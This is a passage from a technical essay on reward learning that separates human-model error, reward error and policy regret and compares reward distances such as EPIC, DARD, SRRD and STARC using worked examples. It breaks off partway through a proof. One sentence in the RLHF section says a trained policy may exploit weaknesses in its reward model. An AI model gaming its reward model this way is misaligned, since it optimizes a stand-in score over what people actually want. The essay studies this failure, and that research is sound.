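# Policy regret and reward error when the model of the human is wrong

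## What reward error and policy regret are, and how they come apart

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods for estimating what people want, either from what they do or from which of two options they say they prefer. The estimate is a reward function, which gives every outcome a numerical score. Further training then searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use these methods when nobody can write down a good score by hand, as with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of learning from behaviour. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Developers of chat assistants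 use a related method, which learns from comparisons between answers.

Every such estimate relies on a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals produce their choices. The model is misspecified if it doesn't match how the person actually chooses, and in practice every human model is at least slightly misspecified. For instance, most learning algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but decades of behavioural research suggest that neither is true. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that better psychology will ever eliminate misspecification completely, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

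Assessing the harm from a wrong model of the human requires distinguishing three quantities. Human-model error is the gap between how the learning algorithm assumes a person chooses and how the person actually chooses. Reward error is the difference between the reward the algorithm infers and the true reward, which scores outcomes as the person actually values them. There are many ways to measure this difference, and they can disagree badly. Policy regret is the loss in true reward when someone optimizes the inferred reward and uses the resulting policy. These three quantities often don't rise and fall together.

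### States, actions and returns

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world that moves in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend on both. The reward function assigns a number to each step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount γ, between 0 and 1. The return is the discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now.

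A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. Its true return is its expected return under the true reward, and an optimal policy is one with the highest true return. The value of a single action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

In a problem that lasts a single step, the return is just the reward. For example, an agent might choose once among three actions with true rewards A = 1.0, B = 0.9 and C = −10. A and B are almost equally good, and C is far worse.

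### Rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from watching someone act. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour and identified its central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. They used rules of thumb to pick a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead computed a probability distribution over rewards. They also distinguished between wanting the reward itself, as an economist might to learn what people value, and wanting it only as a means to a good policy. An error that ruins the answer for one purpose may not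 matter for the other.

Even when the aim is a good policy, the usual reason to infer a person's reward instead of copying their behaviour is transfer, meaning the use of that reward in an environment other than the one it came from. Economists have long done this. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study then used those preferences to predict what would happen under tax rates that Denmark had never tried, which it could not have done by copying the drivers' behaviour.

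Three human models dominate the field. The simplest assumes that the person acts optimally, and such a person always takes A. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. The person takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a in state s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′ and the number β sets how reliably the person picks the better ones. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person facing the three actions takes A about 52.5% of the time, B about 47.5%, and C about nine times in a million.

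Maximum causal entropy, the remaining standard model, looks the same in a one-step problem but differs over longer ones. It describes a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random, so the value of an action now accounts for noise in later choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may sensibly take the direct train, though someone who never missed one would choose the faster route.

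### Rewards from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward from human judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on answers people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In the simplest version of the theory, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and each prompt is a separate one-step problem.

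The human model in this pipeline is normally the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

A person who fits the model would prefer A to B in 52.5% of comparisons and A to C in 99.998%. These probabilities are those of Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats RLHF and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning within one framework, because both assume choice probabilities of this exponential form.

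Fitting means choosing the reward that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level, and adding 5 to every answer's score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. In the last stage, developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the trained policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting policy. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The need for this penalty implies that the inferred reward is a stand-in for the true one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes this stage of RLHF as decision making with a misspecified objective.

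### Policy regret and the chain that leads to it

Policy regret is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy obtained by optimizing the inferred reward. Zhu and colleagues call this quantity suboptimality. (In online learning theory, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses "policy regret" for a player's loss relative to the best alternative sequence of moves, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted to those moves.) Normalized regret is regret divided by the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the three-action problem that gap is 11, so choosing B gives a regret of 0.1, or about 0.009 normalized, and choosing C gives the maximum, 11.

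A wrong model of the human distorts the inferred reward, which may then lead to a worse policy. Each step can amplify the error or reduce it.

Suppose a person chooses with β = 2 and the algorithm assumes β = 1. The person's choices are more decisive than β = 1 would predict, so the algorithm doubles the inferred rewards to 2.0, 1.8 and −20, up to an additive constant. The reward for C is now off by 10, but A is still the best action, so the regret is zero. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that, in entropy-based human models, a wrong guess about the demonstrator's randomness only rescales the reward. Under a KL penalty, this rescaling can change the policy, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

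Skalse and Abate prove that even mild errors about how the person discounts future rewards, or about how the environment responds to actions, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct tiny biases that also cause large reward errors, but they give conditions under which the reward error stays in proportion to the human-model error. They bound the reward error but not regret. They point out that some environments magnify small differences between two rewards, so nobody can bound performance without knowing something about the environment where the reward will be used.

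Rawat and Rust describe a trick reward that assigns each action the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, whoever the person is and however they choose. If the human model is right, optimizing this reward in the original environment also gives the same policy as optimizing the true reward, but the two policies can differ if the environment changes. A perfect fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. A false human model may also cause no visible failure in the fitting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the procedure still returns a well-defined reward, though it may not be the person's own.

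### A harmless large error and a harmful small one

Even with these three actions, reward error and regret can be completely unrelated. The table compares two inferred rewards with the true reward. Its error column gives the mean squared error over the training data, assuming that C makes up one training case in a million and A and B split the rest equally.

| | A | B | C | Action chosen | Mean squared error | Regret |
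|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | −10 | A | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred reward, wrong everywhere | 50 | 3 | −2 | A | about 1,200 | 0 |
| Inferred reward, wrong only on C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | C | about 0.0001 | 11 |

The reward of 50, 3 and −2 describes the person's values very badly. It overrates A by 49 and makes C seem only slightly bad. But it still ranks A highest, so a policy that takes the highest-ranked action has no regret.

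The reward of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 is correct on 999,999 of a million training cases and off by 11.1 on the other. Its mean squared error is therefore 11.1² / 1,000,000, or about 0.0001, which is roughly ten million times smaller than the harmless reward's error. An engineer checking it on similar data would find it nearly perfect. But the policy that optimizes it takes C every time, which gives a normalized regret of 1, the worst possible.

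The one-in-a-million rate is plausible, since a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1.2 would take C almost exactly that often. People avoid terrible actions, so their demonstrations provide little data about the actions where a mistake does the most harm.

### What a worst-case error bound guarantees

A basic guarantee rules out such disasters, but it requires the inferred reward to be within e of the true reward for every state and action. For any fixed policy, the discounted rewards under the two functions then differ by at most e at the first step, γe at the second, γ²e at the third, and so on, so the total return differs by at most e/(1 − γ).

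Now compare the truly best policy, π*, with the policy π̂ that is best under the inferred reward. Write J for true return and Ĵ for return under the inferred reward. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2e/(1 − γ).

The outer steps use the bound on the difference in return, once for each policy. The middle step holds because π̂ is by definition the best policy under the inferred reward. So regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out both parts of this argument for rewards between 0 and 1. With e = 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, regret is at most 2, and the largest possible return is 100. For any discount, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) and the bound is 2e times that, so the bound rules nothing out once e reaches 0.5.

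In the three-action problem, C can overtake A only if the errors on the two actions add up to at least 11, so the policy avoids C whenever the inferred reward is within 5.5 of the truth for every action. Much smaller errors can make B overtake A. If the inferred reward underrates A and overrates B by slightly more than 0.05 each, the policy takes B and its regret is 0.1. That is almost exactly 2e, so the factor of 2 cannot be reduced.

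The derivation assumes that the learner optimizes the inferred reward exactly and knows how the environment works. For inexact optimization, Zhuoran Yang's lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* add a term for how far the final policy falls short of the best score under the inferred reward. Errors about the environment can cause far more regret. If the reward is exactly right and the discount is 0.99, but the learner's transition probabilities misplace half a percent of the probability at each step, the classic version of the bound allows a regret of 99 out of 100. Lobel and Parr's sharper version still allows about 66.

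But no data set guarantees a small error everywhere, and most of the later research concerns this problem. Fitting a reward to demonstrations or comparisons controls the average error, weighted by how often each situation occurs in the data, while regret depends on a different weighting. Yang's notes show that when the dynamics are known, the error in a policy's predicted return is the sum of the reward errors over the situations that policy visits. A policy that always takes C gives C a weight of 1, a million times its weight in training, so the average squared error rises from 0.0001 to 123. Optimization makes such a shift likely, because it favours actions with a high inferred reward, including those that have one by mistake.

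Gathering more data of the same kind may not reduce policy regret. Zhu and colleagues study the favourable case in which the human model is correct and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The data-weighted error of the fitted reward then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But they construct problems in which the policy that optimizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one. They obtain a good regret guarantee by penalizing actions that rarely appear in the data, though this requires an assumption about coverage, which is how well the training data include the situations that the optimized policy will reach.

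## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

In the three-action problem, the mean squared error of the harmless reward was ten million times that of the harmful one. Weighting the three actions equally still ranks the two rewards in the wrong order, since the Euclidean distance from the true reward, (1, 0.9, −10), is about 50 for the harmless reward and 11 for the harmful one.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes how it ranks policies, but can move it any distance from the original. If R is the true reward above, then 1000R is about 10,000 away from R but leads to the same behaviour. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R are only 0.02 apart, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

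An alternative is to train a policy on the inferred reward and score that policy with the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They object that training takes a lot of computation, that a poor score may only mean that training failed, and that a good score applies only to the environment where the test took place. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that they prefer A to C and C to B. The trained agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the person likes least.

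Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the two rewards directly, without training anything. Their method and its successors remove the differences that can't affect behaviour and measure the difference that remains.

### Differences that cannot affect behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states turns one into the other.

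Potential shaping starts from an arbitrary score Φ for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every score cancels except that of the starting state. A policy has no influence over where it starts, so the return of every policy moves by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere. Shaping preserves the ranking whatever the environment's dynamics are, and engineers use it to make rewards easier to learn from.

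Whether redistributing reward preserves expected returns depends on the dynamics. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching one state and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for either, so switching between them changes no policy's expected return. The reward for a transition that never happens can also take any value without affecting expected returns.

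### EPIC

The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping and scaling. It begins by canonicalizing each reward, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping R with Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The averages that start from s′ and from s contribute −γΦ(s′) and +Φ(s), which cancel the added terms, and the remaining averages of Φ cancel one another.

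EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

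Gleave and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of nine squares with two rewards that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. The rollout method would therefore treat them as equivalent. But one reward penalizes a cliff beside the path. If the agent sometimes slips, only the best policy for that reward takes a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

They also prove a regret bound. If π is the best policy for the true reward R and π̂ the best for the inferred reward R̂, then

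J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K ‖R‖₂ D(R, R̂) / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward, and K is the largest factor by which either policy overuses a transition compared with the coverage distribution. The bound needs no knowledge of the dynamics beyond K, so it extends to environments that nobody has tested. It can be very loose, though. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can reach 32² × 4 = 4,096. If every reward is 1 or −1, the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss unless the EPIC distance is below about 0.00003.

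In practice EPIC did much better than that. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards, one fitted to reward labels and one to comparisons, were at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. Policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them scored −27 and −31. The pattern held when the researchers moved the wall and trained new policies. The imitating policies trained alongside the two bad rewards did well in the original maze, so judging the rewards by those policies would have missed the problem.

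In the same experiment, the researchers designed one reward to fool the method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. With transitions from an agent moving at random, the EPIC distance was 0.017, lower than for either good reward. With transitions from an expert, it was 0.00005. Policies trained on this reward scored −30. Only a mixture of random and expert movement reached the spot often enough to reveal the difference, giving a distance of 0.40. As with action C, a distance computed from sampled data can miss errors where that data has gaps.

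### Rewards for transitions that never happen

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that no action connects, because moves between them might be possible in a later environment. But a learned reward has no training data about these moves, so it may assign them almost any value. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

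Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. The comparison step is the same as in EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in a simulation where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. Policies trained on one learned reward scored 12.0, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward, which was harder to learn from. The distance between the two rewards was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, EPIC wrongly rated a learned reward whose policies scored 33 as slightly closer to the true reward than one whose policies scored 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 barely reflected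 how much worse the first reward was.

DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward depends smoothly on distance to a goal. Noise in the learned reward then hides the differences that DARD relies on. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD's last term can still use impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and need not be reachable from S′. Their example has three states in a fixed cycle and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive. Wulfe and colleagues also do not prove a regret bound for DARD.

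A related problem arises when the data contain only a small share of the possible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 pairs of states. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. EPIC's sample formula divides by the number of transitions in a full dataset, so the missing ones in effect count as zeros and the shaping no longer cancels.

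They measured the effect of missing transitions in an example with eight states, where canonicalization should have returned the same value however they shaped the reward. Over 1,000 random shapings, the standard deviation of EPIC's result was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77 percent missing.

Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the transitions that follow each state in the data, then adds four more averages to cancel the remaining shaping. The shaping error still left, relative to the size of the canonical reward, is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest shaping score and Z the largest reward. This comparison somewhat overstates SRRD's advantage, because the measure divides by an upper bound that grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms where the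 others have four.

The experiments are better evidence. On grids of 400 squares, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled pairs of rewards that differed only by shaping, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with much less data than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did little better than a plain correlation without canonicalization. The researchers also used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from, across seven domains and four sources of rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. However, a distance could be good at identifying agents and mediocre at predicting regret.

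### STARC

EPIC, DARD and SRRD all target shaping and leave redistribution in place. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, removes both. One of their canonicalization formulas fixes any policy π, such as acting at random, and computes

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is the next state and V(s) is the expected return from following π from state s onwards. The result is the gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π all along. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes this gain. STARC then divides the canonical reward by its length, which removes scaling, and measures the distance between the two results.

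Nyanhongo and colleagues find it somewhat contradictory that a method meant to avoid computationally demanding policy training needs to estimate value functions. The objection has some merit in large environments, where estimating V requires its own neural network. But the policy π stays fixed, so estimating V only requires evaluating one policy, not searching for the best one.

Skalse and Abate state their theorems about misspecified human models using a standard version of STARC. This version replaces each reward with the shortest equivalent one, scales that to length 1, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the two results, which gives a value between 0 and 1. In a one-step problem, the shortest equivalent reward is the reward minus its average. Before scaling, the true reward (1, 0.9, −10) becomes (3.7, 3.6, −7.3), and the harmful reward (1, 0.9, 1.1) becomes (0, −0.1, 0.1). These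 two vectors point in almost opposite directions.

| True reward | Inferred reward | Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9, −10) | (1000, 900, −10,000) | 10,080 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.001, 0.0009, −0.01) | (−0.001, −0.0009, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.9, −10) | (50, 3, −2) | 49.7 | 0.46 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9, −10) | (1, 0.9, 1.1) | 11.1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| (1, 0.9, −10) | (0.9, 1, −10) | 0.14 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

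The STARC distance from the true reward is much larger for the harmful reward than for the harmless one, and it is tiny for the reward that only swaps A and B.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a reward distance d. It is sound if a small distance guarantees low regret. More exactly, there must be a constant U such that, whenever the inferred reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

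J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d.

This covers any change of policy that is an improvement under the inferred reward, including a switch from the best policy under the true reward to the best policy under the inferred one.

A distance is complete if a large value guarantees that some such change does serious harm. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition and has

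J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L × (max J − min J) × d.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. They also prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one.

The reason is geometric. Each policy makes each transition with some frequency, discounted over time, and its return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. The lists of frequencies for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and the reward determines the direction across that shape in which return increases. Canonicalization discards the part of the reward that points out of the shape, which can't affect how policies rank. The remaining difference between the true and inferred rewards is the angle between their directions. If the angle is small, a change of policy that increases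 return under the inferred reward can't reduce true return by much. If it is large, there are two policies with the same return under the inferred reward but very different true returns.

In a one-step problem with three actions, the constant U is easy to find. Let r and r̂ be the normalized true and inferred rewards, d the STARC distance between them, and Δ the change in action probabilities. The inferred return doesn't fall, so r̂·Δ ≥ 0, and the true loss −r·Δ is at most (r̂ − r)·Δ. Since r̂ − r has length 2d and Δ has length at most √2, the loss is at most 2√2d. The gap between the best and worst action under r is at least 1.22, and dividing the loss by this gap gives a normalized regret of at most 2.31d. A STARC distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees a normalized regret below 0.24. In longer problems the constants depend on the environment, and the general theorems show only that they exist,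 so a reported distance alone doesn't give a numerical bound on regret.

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. It is incomplete because it ignores redistribution. Suppose one reward function gives 1 if taking a certain action in a certain state leaves the agent there, and 0.1 if it moves the agent to another state. A second reward function swaps these two values, and both give 0 otherwise. Whatever the dynamics, both functions favour taking that action in that state as often as possible, and they rank all policies identically, yet their EPIC distance is greater than zero.

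A counterexample to soundness uses two reward functions that disagree completely about every transition that can happen but give the same enormous rewards for transitions that can't. If the comparison includes the impossible transitions, their shared rewards dominate the correlation. The EPIC distance is then close to zero, although the best policy for one reward function is the worst for the other. This doesn't contradict the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, because their bound grows with the size of the rewards, which are enormous here. Skalse and colleagues reply that the loss is meaningful only relative to how much return there was to gain or lose. That seems right for judging a reward function in a known environment.

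In return, EPIC offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on one set of dynamics. A STARC distance applies to a single environment and a single discount. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards with distance zero in one environment can have the maximum distance, 1, in another, however slightly the dynamics differ. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and we add a million to the reward for reaching the first and subtract a million from the reward for reaching the second. The expected reward doesn't change. But if the probabilities shift to 51 percent for the first state and 49 percent for the second, the same modification adds 20,000 to the expected reward each time the action is taken. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. This works if those dynamics are available to sample from,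 and EPIC remains useful when they aren't.

### Tests against measured regret

To test how well the distances track regret, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. They tried 223 measures, varying the canonicalization, the scaling and the final distance. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. For STARC, it was 0.856 with the same Euclidean scaling and distance that the other two use, and 0.873 with sums of absolute values instead. When both used the same scaling and distance, STARC's canonicalization gave a higher correlation than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations.

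The regret in this test was the loss from switching between the two optimal policies, which is narrower than the worst case the theorems cover. So STARC is also somewhat useful for predicting how an optimized policy will do, at least on average and in small random environments. But a correlation of 0.873 accounts for only about three quarters of the variation in regret. The correlation for EPIC's canonicalization fell to 0.052 with a poor choice of scaling and final distance.

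Those environments were small enough to calculate the distance exactly. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a continuous range of positions, Skalse and colleagues had to use samples to estimate it, with a version of STARC that ranges from 0 to 2. When they compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself, the estimate was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward that added a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

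The estimates are in the expected order, but their values are badly off. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise can only increase the estimate because it adds up absolute values. That doesn't explain why the estimate for the negated reward was below the correct distance of 2. Unrelated rewards of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, and separate noise in the two rewards would pull every estimate towards that figure. This fits both the high estimates for equivalent rewards and the low estimate for the negated reward. Whatever the cause, two rewards with an estimated distance of 0.9 in a large environment could still be equivalent.

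### A large distance with the same best action

An exact STARC distance can be large even when the optimized policy is optimal under the true reward. Suppose the true reward for three actions is (1, 0.9, 0) and the inferred reward is (1, 0, 0.9). Subtracting the average of 0.633 gives (0.367, 0.267, −0.633) and (0.367, −0.633, 0.267). Their correlation is −0.335, so the distance is √(1.335/2), or about 0.82 out of a possible 1. The first action has the highest value under both rewards, so a learner that optimizes the inferred reward exactly has no regret.

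A large STARC distance doesn't show that the optimized policy is bad. The STARC distance between two rewards is zero only when they rank all policies the same way, and many more pairs of rewards agree on the best policy. Skalse and Abate expect that rewards with the same optimal policies will often be far apart, because they can rank the other policies very differently.

The two reward functions do rank some policies differently in this example, though. A policy that takes A nine times in ten and B otherwise has a true return of 0.99 and an inferred return of 0.9. Always taking C also has an inferred return of 0.9, but its true return is zero. The inferred reward therefore gives no reason to prefer the first policy, even though switching to the second would lose 99 percent of the available return.

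Whether this matters depends on how far the optimization goes. With a KL penalty of weight w, the best trained policy multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(reward/w) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy takes A once in a thousand times, B half the time and C the rest, for a true return of 0.451. With w = 0.2, before rescaling, training on the inferred reward multiplies A's probability by 148 and C's by 90, and leaves B's unchanged. After rescaling, C has 98.6 percent of the probability, and the true return falls to 0.013. A becomes the most likely action only if w is below about 0.016.

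## How an error in the human model becomes an error in the reward

The distances described so far compare two rewards that are already specified. A learner watching a person has to infer the reward from the person's choices, using an assumption about what produces them. How much a wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward depends on the inference method.

### Why more data does not remove the error

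Most methods use maximum likelihood, which means picking the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the person takes action a with probability p(a), and the model predicts probability q(a; r) for someone whose reward is r. After many choices, the average log-probability per choice approaches Σ p(a) log q(a; r). The reward that maximizes this sum also minimizes

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a; r) ),

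because the two quantities always add up to Σ p(a) log p(a), which doesn't depend on r. D is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, then, the learner settles on the reward whose predicted behaviour is closest, in this sense, to what the person does. If the human model is wrong, that reward need not be the true one.

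Suppose a person chooses among the three actions with true rewards A = 1.0, B = 0.9 and C = −10. They are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, except that 3 percent of the time they stop paying attention and pick at random. These lapses raise the frequency of C from nine in a million to about 1 percent. A learner that assumes β = 1 and no lapses can match the person's choice frequencies exactly, but it infers the wrong rewards. It estimates that A is better than B by 0.098, close to the true gap of 0.1, and better than C by 3.9, when the true gap is 11. More data from the same person would make the learner more certain of the 3.9 estimate without correcting it.

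This does no harm in the original problem, where A still comes first. But suppose someone uses the inferred reward in a new problem, where the agent can have B for certain or take a gamble that usually gives A and occasionally gives C. Under the true reward, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of C is below 0.9 percent, but an agent using the inferred reward accepts a chance of up to 2.5 percent.

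*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates behavioural misspecification, where the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions are too simple to represent the right answer. Its bounds cover estimation and approximation errors within the assumed human model, so we couldn't use a narrow bound around 3.9 to judge how far away 11 is.

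### A tiny bias that misleads completely

Hong and colleagues show that a small human-model error doesn't guarantee a small reward error. They describe the reward by a list of parameters, θ, and measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure human-model error as the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Their negative result uses the strictest version of this measure, the largest divergence over all states and all possible rewards.

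They prove that the reward error can be huge even when this divergence is tiny. Given any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed human model and any finite data set, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the theorem is more than half the largest possible. (If the inferred parameter lies in the middle of its range, no true value can be that far away, and the right figure is about a quarter. The argument survives the correction.)

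In the paper's example, a person makes a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). If θ is near 1, high numbers earn more, and if θ is near 0, low numbers do. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees the person choose a number close to 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. The person fits this assumption except when θ is below 0.001. They are then a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny window around the one the learner saw. Anyone who knew this would infer that θ is close to 0, the opposite preference. Narrowing the window can make the divergence between the person and the model arbitrarily small.

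If the observed choice is 0.99 and the divergence is 0.01, the window must be less than a trillionth wide, and the person's choice falls inside it about once in 2,000 times. So the learner goes wrong only after a rare observation, and a smaller bias would make that observation even rarer. The theorem requires every recorded action to be the person's single most probable one, but when actions are continuous, even the most probable point can lie in a region the person hardly ever chooses from.

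Hong and colleagues make the same point in general terms when they note that the construction places the bias on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which need not be typical of the person. That is a good reason not to worry about this construction, but it proves nothing about ordinary biases.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

For ordinary biases they offer a positive result. It requires the human model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. To see what this means, take any one choice and plot the log of its predicted probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ², for some positive constant c. If θ* is the true parameter list and θ̂ the inferred one, then

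‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is now the divergence between the person's behaviour and the behaviour that the model predicts for θ*, averaged over the states the person actually visits. The model can be badly wrong about people with other goals, or about situations that never arise, without loosening the bound.

With unlimited data the proof takes a few lines. Let L(θ) be the average of minus the log-probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the person's choices. The learner picks the θ̂ that minimizes L. The slope of L is zero there, and L curves upwards at a rate of at least c, so

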